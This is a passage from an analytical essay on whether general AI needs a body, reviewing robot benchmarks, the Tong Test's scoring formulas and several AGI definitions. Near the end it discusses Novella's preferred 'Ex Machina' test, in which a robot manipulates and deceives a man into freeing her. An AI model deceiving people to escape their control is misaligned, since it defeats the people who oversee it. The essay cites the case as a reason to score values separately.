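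Chalmers asks us to imagine an AI with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This seems conceivable. He argues that we should treat something conceivable as possible unless we find a reason against it, then examines several candidate reasons. One is the theory that every concept consists partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Others are theories that thinking involves the body or movement. Similarly, the evidence suggests that some thinking does, not that all of it must.

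A pure thinker could think about numbers, causes and itself, but it couldn't fully grasp redness or what it is like to walk. It could think of water only by a description, such as "the stuff with these properties". Language would let it think about many more things. It could think about Barack Obama himself after reading about him, because people's use of his name ultimately goes back to the man. Chalmers believes that language models could refer to things in the same way if they can think, but he doesn't argue that they can think.

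The weakest step in Chalmers's argument is from what we can conceive to what is possible. A false mathematical statement, for example, may seem conceivably true until someone disproves it. Chalmers acknowledges that science might discover some hidden feature of thought that requires the senses. He also thinks that a human born without any senses would very likely never learn to think. His argument is therefore about what is possible for some mind, and gives little guidance on how to build one.

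A mind can have some gaps in its experience and still be generally intelligent, so a defender of embodiment can't conclude that a mind isn't general just because it has such gaps. People who have been blind from birth, for example, have no visual experience of red, and they are generally intelligent. This example doesn't establish how many gaps are compatible with general intelligence.

A person with locked-in syndrome is conscious and may still think as well as before, despite being able to move little more than the eyes. General intelligence therefore doesn't require the present ability to handle objects. A defender of embodiment can reply that this person learned about the world through an active body and can still see and hear. People with severe physical disabilities from birth can develop general intelligence without ever having been able to walk or use their hands skilfully, which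 answers part of this reply. But they too have senses, so these cases suggest that general intelligence doesn't require physical skill and leave open whether a mind needs perception.

Chalmers also asks whether senses improve thinking. OpenAI gave exams to versions of GPT-4 trained with and without images, and they usually got similar scores. Other researchers found that models trained on text about colours arrange those colours in nearly the same pattern as models trained on pictures. Text seems to contain much of what pictures could teach, at least for answering written questions. These results provide little evidence about physical tasks such as picking up a wet cup.

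### Whether movement has to come first

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, use evolution to argue for embodiment. Animals have been perceiving and moving for more than 500 million years. The roboticist Hans Moravec called abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old", and said it works only because much older skills support it. Zador and colleagues infer that most of the work of building general AI is matching the perceptual and motor abilities of animals. They expect the remaining step to human intelligence to be much smaller.

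Proponents of the embodied Turing test note that computers could beat anyone at chess, but no robot could walk to a shelf, take down the set, lay out the pieces and move them during a game. Their test would compare artificial animals with living ones, so an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam as a real beaver does. The artificial animal may be a robot or a simulation, so their argument supports either kind of body.

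Neuroscience gives some support to the view that general intelligence needs a body. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) reports that neurons in the visual part of a mouse's brain also respond to the mouse's own running and whisker movements, so perception and movement are closely connected in mice. But evolution produced this connection, and engineers may be able to reach similar abilities in a different way.

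Recent progress in AI hasn't followed the order that Zador and colleagues recommend, in which machines acquire an animal's physical skills before abstract reasoning. GPT-6 Astra answers nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, while the best robot systems still fail at about half of ordinary household tasks, even in simulation.

Zador and colleagues could answer that language models get their understanding from people, who wrote the training text after years of moving around in the world. That may be true, but it would mean only that someone must have had the physical experience, not necessarily the system itself, which could learn enough from the text.

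### Household tasks in simulation

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2025, tests simulated robots on complete household activities, such as tidying a bedroom and washing dog toys. The robot has a wheeled base, a torso and two arms with grippers. It receives images and depth measurements from cameras on its head and wrists, and information about its own position and joints. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, the 2026 competition had 100 tasks in seven homes, along with 20,000 demonstrations in which people controlled the robot remotely.

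The main score, Q, gives partial credit. If a task requires four conditions and the robot satisfies three, Q is 0.75 but the task does not count as complete. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winning team in 2025 completed 12.4% of its test attempts and had a Q of 0.26, while several teams completed none.

The 2026 winner, The North Star, completed 48.2% and had a Q of 0.683. The second-placed team completed 41.2%. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes that team's system and lists the official results. Scores rose despite a stricter time limit of 1.5 times the average human demonstration, instead of twice. On the 50 tasks from 2025, the second-placed system completed about 38% of the public test scenes, compared with 11.2% for the 2025 winner, so the new tasks can't explain the improvement.

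These systems are still far from general. Every task came with 200 demonstrations, so developers could prepare for each one, which is the problem Chollet raised about known tasks. The system by He, Ye and colleagues also has an extra trained component for each of 17 groups of tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a single trained model. That model receives a learned code for one of the 100 tasks instead of reading an instruction, so nobody could give it a new task just by describing it.

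The systems are also unreliable. A single fixed version of the system built by He, Ye and colleagues completes 40.9% of the scenes. Counting the best result that any earlier version or setting achieved in each scene raises this to 79.5%. Much of the remaining difficulty is therefore in doing consistently what some version has already done once.

### A language model at the controls

Larchenko and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra control of the robot on 14 tasks that their own model did badly on. Astra's average Q score was 0.639, and their model's was 0.108. On the brisket-cooking task, Astra scored 0.33 and 1.0 in two scenes it hadn't practised in, while their trained model averaged 0.07.

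Astra looked at the camera images, measured positions from the depth data and wrote short programs that set goals, such as where to put a gripper. Ordinary control software then worked out the joint movements and moved the robot. Before the test, Astra had practised the same tasks in other scenes, where it could save the simulation, retry a difficult part and study human demonstrations. It kept what it had learned in its conversation and notes, and the model's weights didn't change.

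The evidence fits poorly with the idea that machines must master movement before they can reason well. Astra, a general-purpose model, used its ability to reason, program and interpret images to control a body that others had designed. But control software handled much of what Zador and colleagues mean by motor skill, and the result doesn't show that Astra could do without it. The choice of tasks also favoured Astra, because Larchenko and colleagues picked ones on which their own model was weak and, in many cases, Astra had already done better in trials.

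A broader test avoids this selection. He, Ye and colleagues report that SenseNova, in a test it ran itself, used GPT-6 Astra on all 100 tasks and completed 37%, close to the specialised systems. It tried each task only once, so the margin of error is nine or ten percentage points. An average task took more than 400 minutes and 70 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), including preparation.

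Help from people can also raise such results. In *RoboHarness* (Qu and colleagues, 2026), a smaller general model controlled the robot on ten tasks from 2025, with a mean Q of 0.445. But a person had written a separate prompt for each task, including a procedure for doing it, so the score reflects that person's planning as well as the model's ability to follow the plan.

### Real robots and the coffee test

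Results on physical robots come from different tasks and rules, so the figures in the following table give only a rough picture.

| Test | System | Setting | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR 2025 | Winner | Simulated home, 50 tasks | 12.4% |
| BEHAVIOR 2026 | The North Star, winner | Simulated home, 100 tasks | 48.2% |
| BEHAVIOR 2026, SenseNova's own test | GPT-6 Astra | Simulated home, 100 tasks | 37% |
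| RoboChallenge, January 2026 | Spirit v1.5 | Real robots, 30 tasks | 50.33% |
| Tests by AutoLab | A²-WLA | Real robot, 12 tabletop tasks | 57.92% |
| Tests by AutoLab | π0.5 | Real robot, 12 tabletop tasks | 26.67% |

RoboChallenge tests companies' models on real robots, with everyday tasks such as putting objects in place. China Daily (2026) reported that Spirit v1.5, from the Chinese company Spirit AI, led the RoboChallenge ranking in January, ahead of π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), AutoLab, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, compared its A²-WLA model with π0.5 on tasks that included storage, food preparation and tool use. Developers who test their own model can choose tasks that suit it, so the RoboChallenge result is better evidence for comparing companies.

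General models are starting to compete with robot models. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* notes that GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public robot models compared on the 42 tasks of RoboDojo, a benchmark that combines simulated and real-robot tests. Astra still had difficulty with precise and fast movements.

In 2010 Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed the best-known informal test of embodied intelligence, in which a machine has to go into an average American home and make coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Ben Goertzel and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have since included the test in their definitions of AGI.

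AutoLab's robot can prepare filter coffee in about four minutes. When it failed at one of two steps that involve handling the filter, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials for one step and 8 of 100 for the other. Adding a component that took account of what had just happened raised these figures to 94 and 82. This is a large improvement at two difficult steps, but making coffee involves many others. If a robot had to complete ten steps and succeeded at each one 94% of the time, independently of the rest, it would make the coffee only 54% of the time. At 99% per step, this would rise to about 90%.

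Wozniak's robot would also have to work in a home it had never seen. It would need to find the coffee, work out how to use an unfamiliar machine and perhaps wash a mug. AutoLab's result shows that a robot can make coffee with equipment its developers have prepared it for, which is a much easier task.

Even success in an unfamiliar home would be limited evidence of general intelligence, because a company could train a robot for this one famous test in thousands of kitchens. Failure wouldn't be conclusive either, since a person who can't use their arms might also fail. The test would be more informative if the organisers named the chore only after the robot had entered the house.

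### What a robot's score measures

A simulator may leave out what makes a task hard for a real robot. In the tests by Larchenko and colleagues, the simulated depth camera gave positions accurate to about a thousandth of a millimetre. Real depth cameras are much less accurate. The simulation also paused while Astra was computing. A typical attempt took about 38 minutes, roughly 17 times longer than the simulated events. An agent this slow could tidy an empty kitchen but would react too late to a falling cup.

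Skills may not transfer even between simulations. Larchenko and colleagues found that Astra's early practice with a lighter robot base and different cameras didn't carry over to the official robot. eWeek's *AGIBOT World Challenge 2026 Tests Humanoid Robots in Real-World Settings* (2026) describes growing industry concern that success in simulation may not carry over to physical machines. In June the robot maker AGIBOT (2026) held a competition that drew 526 teams and moved from simulation to tests on real robots.

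The gap between simulated and real performance is hard to estimate from published scores. A²-WLA completed 93.98% of attempts in RoboTwin, a simulated test of two-armed handling, and 57.92% on AutoLab's real robot. But the tasks were different, so the difference of 36 percentage points doesn't measure how much performance drops on a real robot. Testers would have to build simulated copies of the real tasks, run several systems in both settings, and check whether the same systems do best in both.

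A poor score may also come from the body. A robot with simple grippers might understand how to open a jar but be unable to hold the lid. The tools connecting a model to its body can also affect the score. Astra missed objects by centimetres when Larchenko and colleagues estimated positions from image pixels, but using depth data corrected this with the same model. In their experience, such changes to the tools mattered more than the wording of the prompts. The Tong Test's plan to supply missing abilities through an adapter would create a similar difficulty, because the adapter's quality would affect the score.

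Comparing an AI system with people controlling the same robot helps show how many of the system's failures come from the body. If people complete 95% of the tasks through the robot's own cameras and arms, and the AI system completes 50%, the body can explain only a small part of the AI's failures. If people complete 55%, a better robot might help more than a better model. BEHAVIOR's demonstrations partly provide this comparison, since people completed the tasks by controlling the same simulated robot. The robot can therefore physically do the tasks, and better control would prevent many of the failures.

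Physical trials also take a long time. Larchenko and colleagues could run 1,000 simulated attempts in about 20 hours on eight machines, for about $300. Making 1,000 pots of filter coffee at four minutes each would take one real robot 67 hours, excluding any washing between attempts. AutoLab ran 20 trials of each tabletop task with each model. For a task that a robot completes about half the time, 20 trials leave a margin of error of roughly 22 percentage points. Over all 240 trials, the margin falls to about six points, so A²-WLA's 31-point lead over π0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The results for individual tasks are much less certain.

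Real trials are also hard to repeat exactly, because the light changes and nobody can put every object back in the same place. RoboArena, which tests robots at several sites, has evaluators compare two systems at a time without knowing which is which, so they can't favour a particular company. The results can be combined into a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show how good the systems are, since the best of ten robots might still drop every second cup.

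## How the criteria become scores, and the first results

Unlike a ranking, the Tong Test is supposed to show how far a system has developed, whichever other systems took the test.

### A profile of six numbers

Peng and colleagues score an agent on six dimensions. Five belong to the U-system, which measures abilities: vision, natural language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning. The sixth is the V-system, which measures values. Each dimension has five levels, with more complex tasks at higher levels. An agent's level in a dimension is the level of the hardest task it can complete, so its result is a list of six numbers.

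Most household tasks need several dimensions at once. In the paper's example, clearing a table requires vision at level 2, motor skill at level 3, cognition and reasoning at level 3, and values at level 2. An agent that clears the table without being told to has shown at least these levels in all four. The task provides no evidence about its language or its ability to learn. If the agent was told to clear the table, success is poor evidence about its values, since it may only have been obeying.

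The tester learns much less from a failure. Suppose an agent has to notice that the table needs clearing, see what is on it, decide where everything goes, and carry things without dropping them. If it does each step correctly 90% of the time and errors in the steps are independent, it will clear the table in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66% of attempts. At 80% for each step, it will succeed in only 41%. An agent that sees the table correctly only 66% of the time but never goes wrong in the other three steps will also succeed in 66% of attempts. That agent needs only better vision, while the one that is 90% reliable at each step needs to improve at all four.

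Peng and colleagues suggest examining each dimension separately before testing combinations. Language is fairly easy to test on its own, but a test of motor skill nearly always involves some vision, because an agent has to see a cup before it can pick it up.

The scheme also needs a pass mark, which the paper does not give. If one success in ten attempts is enough, an agent that manages a hard task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of receiving the higher level. If the tester requires nine successes in ten, even the agent that does each step of clearing the table correctly 90% of the time will usually fail.

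Testers must also know which abilities each task requires, but BIGAI's researchers have classified the same tasks in different ways. Zhang and colleagues classify choosing a gift as object understanding and packing luggage as social activity. BIGAI helped to draft the Beijing standard for testing general AI in homes, 北京市市场监督管理局's *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范* (2026). The standard uses choosing a gift to test visual common sense, and packing to test the understanding of objects and their relations.

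The public ranking, BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System*, names the six dimensions but gives scores by task or by the three groups that Zhang and colleagues use. Readers can't look up a model's level in a single dimension, such as vision or learning.

### Levels taken from childhood

Peng and colleagues base the ability levels on early childhood milestones, the judgement of AI experts and AI's development so far. Child development gives them a familiar scale, since most people understand "about as capable as a four-year-old" better than "43 out of 100".

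*人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (彭, 何 and colleagues, 2026) surveyed parents of children aged three to six to find suitable tasks. The first author, 彭, is again Yujia Peng. Parents rated 124 behaviours from −2 (their child couldn't do it at all) to 2 (their child could do it fully). For one item, parents judged whether their child would warn them if they were carrying a pile of books and couldn't see a puddle ahead. The analysis used 333 of the 343 responses.

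The behaviours that improved fastest differed with age. Between three and four, they included opening doors and a sense of belonging to a group. Between four and five, they included finding patterns and building with blocks. Between five and six, children improved fastest at a number-guessing game and at understanding other people's intentions. But age group accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the scores. Some behaviours are much harder than others, which may hide part of the effect of age. Even so, the scores are a weak basis for assigning a precise age to a child, let alone a machine.

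Peng and colleagues also analysed which behaviours tend to occur together in the same children, and found three groups, which they called cognitive reasoning, motor control and social interaction. Vision and language, two of the Tong Test's five ability dimensions, did not form groups of their own, perhaps because nearly all children of this age see and speak well enough for the tasks. The survey therefore supports scoring movement separately from reasoning, but not scoring all five dimensions separately.

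Machines needn't acquire abilities in the same order as children. A child who can pass a level 4 task can nearly always pass the level 2 tasks in that dimension, so the highest level passed summarizes the child's ability well. But within the dimension of cognition and reasoning, a machine might prove a difficult theorem and fail to predict that a tower of blocks will fall. Its highest level would hide this gap, which testers could reveal by reporting the share of tasks the machine passes at each level.

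Peng and colleagues recognise that machines differ from children, so they removed tasks that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten and those that mainly test memory or calculation. This makes sense if the purpose is to find weaknesses, but it biases any estimate of a machine's mental age downward, because it removes tasks on which the machine would beat a six-year-old and keeps those on which it does worse. Removing the tasks that children do better than computers would bias the results against children in the same way.

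Some tests from child psychology also lose their meaning when the subject is a machine. In the mirror test, which Peng and colleagues list among the tests their platform makes possible, an experimenter secretly puts a dot on a child's face and places the child in front of a mirror. A child who touches the dot on her own face has recognised herself. The test is informative about children because nobody has prepared them for it, but an engineer could write a short program that compares the reflection with a stored picture of the robot and touches any spot that differs.

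### The platform and the adapter

The proposed platform has three parts. The infrastructure includes the computers, the stock of digital objects and the headsets people use to take part. The simulated environments generate and run the tasks. The evaluation tools display the scores and help developers find out why a model behaved unexpectedly.

BIGAI's current simulator, *TongSIM*, has 115 indoor scenes, from modern flats and cafés to a medieval castle, as well as a town with traffic. Designers arranged the original interiors by hand. Software makes more by cutting existing homes into rooms and joining the rooms in new combinations at their door frames. It then shifts movable objects slightly and replaces some with others of the same type. Designers discard implausible results.

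These checks limit how quickly BIGAI can supply the new scenes each test needs. A new scene also doesn't necessarily pose a new problem, since an agent that can tidy a bedroom with a green chair can probably tidy one with a red chair.

The platform's adapter would give a system abilities it lacks, such as vision for a text-only model, turning the system into what Peng and colleagues call a "standard AGI model".

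It is then unclear what the profile describes. If a text-only model borrows a vision system and reaches level 4 in vision, that score measures the borrowed system. The model's reasoning score also depends on the borrowed system, because the model can only reason about what that system outputs. Testers could leave the vision entry blank and list every borrowed part beside the result, but the remaining scores would still measure the combination. A model that reasons well might score no better than other models because they all received the same poor description of the room.

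The adapter could be more useful for finding out why an agent fails. The two agents in the example both clear the table in 66% of attempts. If a tester gave both of them perfect vision, the agent with four slightly unreliable skills would rise to 73%, while the one that only had trouble seeing would rise to 100%.

### Seventeen models in a simulated home

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested 17 multimodal models on eight household tasks. The models had no bodies, so the researchers had to add software for perception and action. Each model controlled a virtual human, described in the prompt as "a young girl". At each step, the model received views to the left, front and right. For six of the tasks, it also received a list of objects' names, colours, types and positions. It then chose from a fixed set of commands, some of which combined several movements, such as walking to a cup and picking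 it up.

The table shows the best score out of 100 for each task, along with the scores of the models with the highest and lowest averages.

| Task | Best score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 69.06 (GPT-5) | 68.06 | 6.80 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 (o3) | 48.00 | 6.00 |
| Setting tables | 28.68 (GPT-5) | 26.68 | 4.67 |
| Tidying rooms | 23.22 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 22.77 | 0.42 |
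| Building with blocks | 12.50 (Doubao 1.5) | 10.00 | 0.00 |
| Packing luggage | 12.38 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 12.38 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 8.00 (Grok 3) | 5.05 | 4.60 |
| Finding out what buttons do | 5.00 (Doubao 1.5) | 3.33 | 0.00 |
| Average of the eight tasks | 24.53 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 24.53 | 2.81 |

Five of the eight tasks give partial credit, so for those tasks it is misleading of BIGAI to describe the scores as how often each model completes them. In the jigsaw, each piece in the right place earns points, and in tidying, the score is the share of items that the agent puts away correctly. Gemini, which averaged 24.53, may therefore have completed fewer than a quarter of its tasks.

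Gift selection and counting supplied 59% of Gemini's points, and its average on the other six tasks was 13.4. In the gift task, the model chose presents for occasions such as Mother's Day or a visit to a sick friend. In both tasks it received pictures and an instruction and answered in words. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are better at recognising things than at handling space and carrying out longer activities. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that they did not make the tasks equally difficult. The results table also has no row for random guessing, which might do quite well at choosing from a small set of gifts but would hardly ever pack a suitcase correctly.

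Some of the tasks barely distinguish between the models. All 17 scored between 4.5 and 8 on the jigsaw, where Qwen-VL-plus, the second-weakest model overall, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. The button scores are all multiples of about 1.67, which would be consistent with a test of 60 questions on which the best model answered three correctly. Such results don't show which model understands causes best. The four highest averages are within three points of one another, and the table gives no margins of error, so their order may be due to chance.

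The set-up helped the models in some ways. A list of objects and positions gave them much of the information they would otherwise need vision to get, and ready-made commands handled most of the movement, so these tasks are a poor measure of either skill. The models did badly even with this help, which makes the result more striking. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues added no memory system and did not train the models for the tasks, because they wanted to measure what the models could do by themselves. They accept that this may have lowered the scores.

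No adults or children took the test. Zhang and colleagues assumed that people could do the tasks reliably, because the tasks come from everyday life in early childhood. The assumption is reasonable for a real jigsaw on a table, but a person who had to move every piece by choosing commands from a list might find the task slow and confusing. People also did worse than one might expect on the questions from TEA, BIGAI's task generator.

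The trial covers only part of what the Tong Test's criteria require. Every task used a simulated body, and the button task required causal understanding. But there were only eight types of task, and none of the eight scores measures the agent's values, although choosing a good gift requires some idea of what other people like.

Almost all the tasks also came with an instruction. Two of the six versions of the tidying task did not, and one of these was free exploration. Results from these two versions could have provided the first published evidence about initiative in this simulator, but the results table combines them with results from the versions that had instructions. The scoring rule for tidying also does not suit free exploration, because an agent that finds something else worth doing gets no points for it.

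The results are also out of date. BIGAI's public ranking still has the same five models at the top, all from 2025. The winning success rate in the BEHAVIOR Challenge nearly quadrupled in a year, so newer models would probably do better here too. BIGAI has tested some of the newer models on hidden social norms, but not on these eight tasks.

BIGAI also describes a generalisation test, which extends the eight household tasks to new situations and measures how much performance drops. The public rankings contain no scores for this test or for BIGAI's tests of autonomy and values.

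### Comparing models with six-year-olds

彭 and colleagues gave the eight tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Qwen and Doubao. Each model attempted each task ten times and could earn up to ten points per attempt. The children's scores came from their parents' ratings, and no child entered the simulator. This published comparison is less direct than those BIGAI promises on its website, in which agents and children do the same tasks, such as tidying a room.

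The Beijing standard prints a similar comparison as a worked example, with two models that it does not name.

| Task | Children | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase | 52 | 55 | 5 |
| Understanding buttons | 74 | 40 | 33 |
| Tidying a table | 69 | 30 | 13 |
| Choosing a gift | 57 | 29 | 34 |
| Sorting and counting objects | 70 | 33 | 27 |
| Building with blocks | 74 | 13 | 20 |
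| Cleaning a room | 50 | 24 | 15 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 88 | 15 | 16 |

The standard gives no source for the children's figures. The parent survey is a likely source, since the overall pattern matches the results of 彭 and colleagues. They also found that some models did about as well as six-year-olds at packing, while all four did worse on the other seven tasks.

A parent's rating and a model's score measure different things. If 彭 and colleagues converted the −2 to 2 scale evenly to 0 to 100, a child's 50 means that the parent thinks the child can partly do the task, while a model's 50 means that it earned half the available points. Parents also had in mind a child using her own hands, whereas the models sent commands to a virtual figure. Most six-year-olds would very likely score above 15 on a jigsaw, but the survey can't show by how much they would outscore the models in the simulator. 彭 and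 colleagues acknowledge that they relied on parents' judgement and propose observing children in a laboratory. They also scored the models by hand and did not measure how consistent the scoring was.

The two studies from BIGAI report very different scores on tasks with the same names. In the study by 彭 and colleagues, some models scored above 50 at packing, and scores on the buttons were around 30. None of the 17 models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored above 12.38 at packing or above 5 on the buttons. GPT-4o was tested in both studies, and in Zhang's larger study it scored 8.18 at packing and 3.33 on the buttons. Its score for choosing gifts was higher there, at 46.30 compared with around 30 in the other study. Different versions of the tasks or different scoring rules could explain these differences. But a score can correspond to a child's age only if the task and the scoring stay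 the same. With these two studies, a model could seem to pack like a six-year-old in one and fail almost completely in the other.

In his ICLR abstract, Zhu gave BIGAI's own TongTong an age of three or four, but it is not among the 17 models. The public rankings contain no results for it either, so outsiders can't compare it with GPT-5 or check which tasks that age is based on.

### Formulas for generality and initiative

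The standard from 北京市市场监督管理局, Beijing's market regulator, goes further than the Tong Test paper and gives formulas. Its score for generalising across tasks is:

T = μ − λσ

Here μ is the average of the agent's scores in each category of task, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they vary. The tester chooses λ, usually between 0.5 and 2, to set how heavily uneven performance counts against the agent. Model 1 in the worked example has an average of 29.9 and a standard deviation of 12.7, so with λ = 1 it scores 17.2. Model 2 scores 10.8. By the same formula, the children would score 54.7.

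Subtracting the standard deviation fits the idea of generality, since an agent that does well at one chore and badly at the rest isn't general. But the formula can lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose Model 1's packing score rises from 55 to 75 and its other scores stay the same. Its average rises to 32.4, but the standard deviation rises to 18.2, so its overall score falls from 17.2 to 14.2. Using the lowest category score instead would also discourage narrow specialists, and improving in one category would never reduce it.

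The score within each category has a different weakness. The tester mixes useful tasks with irrelevant ones, and the agent gets credit both for completing the useful tasks and for leaving the others alone:

category score = (tasks correctly completed + tasks correctly ignored) ÷ all tasks

This is a sensible way to catch agents that interfere with everything. But if half the tasks are irrelevant, an agent that never moves will score 50% in every category. Its scores don't vary, so T is also 50%, close to the children's 54.7. Testers should publish a motionless agent's score beside the others.

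For self-set tasks, the tester gives no instruction, sets a time limit and calculates:

initiative score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × coverage

The suggested value of α is 0.5. Coverage is the share of the test's task types that the agent completes. Relevance depends on a list of household needs, such as cleaning and safety, each weighted by importance. A language model measures the similarity between each need and the description of each task the agent chose. The tester then takes the weighted average of these similarities.

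Because the formula averages over all the needs, a vague task can score higher than a useful one. Suppose cleaning, tidying and safety are equally important. "Move the cup away from the edge" might have a similarity of 1.0 to safety, 0.3 to cleaning and 0.4 to tidying, for an average of 0.57. "Look after the home" might have a similarity of 0.6 to each, for an average of 0.60. Counting only the best match for each task would correct this.

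A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to write the list of needs before the test, so an agent earns credit for choosing tasks the testers already had in mind. An agent that noticed a real need missing from the list could get a low mark for it. Peng and colleagues proposed self-set tasks to avoid predetermined lists, but the formula requires one.

### Objections from Goertzel and Novella

Ben Goertzel told Mindplex that general intelligence has many dimensions and that unfinished systems will do well on different ones, so he saw little meaning in a single decisive test. The six-number profile partly addresses this objection because it can show that a system is at level 5 in language and level 1 in motor skill without anyone having to decide whether the system is "general". But a ranking by average score, a single T or a mental age combines the dimensions again, and the results published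 so far by BIGAI and under the Beijing standard take these forms.

A defender could fairly reply to Goertzel's contrast between intelligence and temperature that people used thermometers long before physicists could say what temperature was, and that better instruments helped them find out. But thermometers became useful because different ones came to agree, and the two sets of scores for packing a suitcase don't agree.

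His other objection is that the Tong Test measures "human-capable AGI", not AGI in general. Peng and colleagues could accept this, since they want machines that serve people. But they could then no longer conclude that a system that fails the test lacks general intelligence. A machine that quickly mastered worlds with unfamiliar physics might fail because it lacked everyday human knowledge, such as what to pack for a picnic, and still be generally intelligent.

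The neurologist Steven Novella wrote for The NESS in 2023 that he liked the proposal's direction, but that it listed features of AGI without exactly setting out a test someone could run. BIGAI has since addressed much of this criticism with a simulator, scored tasks and the Beijing formulas. The criticism still partly applies to initiative and values, which the public rankings leave out.

Novella would add theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts and feelings of their own. He prefers the test in the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot has to manipulate a man into setting her free. To succeed, she must understand people and causes and make a plan of her own. Peng and colleagues already say their platform could test theory of mind, and BIGAI has a separate category for "reading the room", or working out from social cues what people believe, want and feel. The robot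 in the film passes by deceiving someone, which is also a reason to score values separately from ability.

Novella's most serious objection is that a powerful enough narrow AI with enough training data could pass any such test. He concludes that people also need to know how the system works. He would find signs of theory of mind much more convincing in a system that nobody had trained to imitate them.

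If a system could deal with every new problem in a home, it would be odd to call it narrow, however it worked. But testers can try only a limited number of problems, and, as Chollet warned, developers may have prepared the system for just those types. Knowing how the developers trained it would help testers judge whether it could cope with other types.

The objection is stronger if the test is supposed to detect consciousness, as Novella seems to intend when he calls AGI a "sentient entity". A perfect imitator might solve every problem without feeling anything. Peng and colleagues suggest that tasks involving self-knowledge, self-control and curiosity might help settle whether a machine is conscious, but a robot with a few lines of code for spotting dots could pass the mirror test of self-recognition.

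## Definitions of general intelligence that leave some criteria out

Peng and colleagues list their five criteria as basic features of AGI. Most other researchers who have tried to define AGI require fewer of them, and they disagree about which ones.

### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a scale called Levels of AGI. To design it, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared nine well-known definitions and tests (*Position*, 2023). The scale rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

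A "competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the next level requires the 99th percentile and the highest requires better results than any human. Each task's comparison group includes only adults who have the skill, so testers would compare a system's English essays with those of fluent writers. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of September 2023 at the "emerging" level. These chatbots could write short essays and simple programs competently but did most other tasks less well.

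Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, because researchers can measure whether a machine solves a problem but have no agreed way to find out whether it is conscious. They therefore do not make causal understanding a separate requirement, although many cognitive tasks would be hard without it.

They also leave physical tasks out of the threshold, as most of the definitions they reviewed do. In their view, the ability to do physical work makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They accept that a machine might need to act in the physical world to learn some of what it has to know, so a body could be part of one route to AGI even though the definition doesn't require one. They do require the ability to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help. Learning new tasks is the closest they come to the Tong Test's demand for unlimited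 tasks.

*Levels of AGI* (2023) rates autonomy on a separate scale, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. A hospital might use a very capable system only as a consultant that answers doctors' questions, and the system's AGI level would be the same as if it worked alone. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that this scale describes how people choose to use a system, not the system's capacity to direct itself. The objection seems right, because the scale would not distinguish an agent that looks for things to do from one that waits for its next order.

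*Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the scale has several levels of performance but only two of generality, narrow and general. A system that could do half of all cognitive tasks well would fit neither, so they propose five levels of generality for AI agents.

### Abilities taken from psychology

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, requires an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. People are the only known example of general intelligence, so Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which they consider the best-supported model of human abilities. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

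One well-known version of the theory has 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones and built ten machine abilities from the rest. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Weighting the ten abilities equally rewards breadth, but the total can still hide a large gap. GPT-5 earned full marks for two abilities and zero for another. A later system could score 90% and still entirely lack an ability that every educated adult has. Anyone using the total should therefore also look at the ten separate scores.

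None of the ten abilities is a tendency to set one's own tasks or to hold good values. This follows from using psychological tests, since an intelligence test doesn't measure what people would choose to do unprompted. Psychologists can also assume that the person taking the test is willing to try, because people have their own motivation, but a tester can't assume this about a machine.

The same theory of human abilities can also support a definition in which the body matters a great deal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calculates generality as:

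generality = 0.5 × (average of four cognitive abilities) + 0.5 × sensorimotor ability

The four cognitive abilities are quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system that averaged 0.9 on them but could not sense or move at all would have a generality of 0.45. The body gets half the weight because there is evidence that it plays a central part in human thought. But the theory describes people, who all have bodies, so it can't show how much a body should count in judging a machine.

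*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a second framework from DeepMind, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

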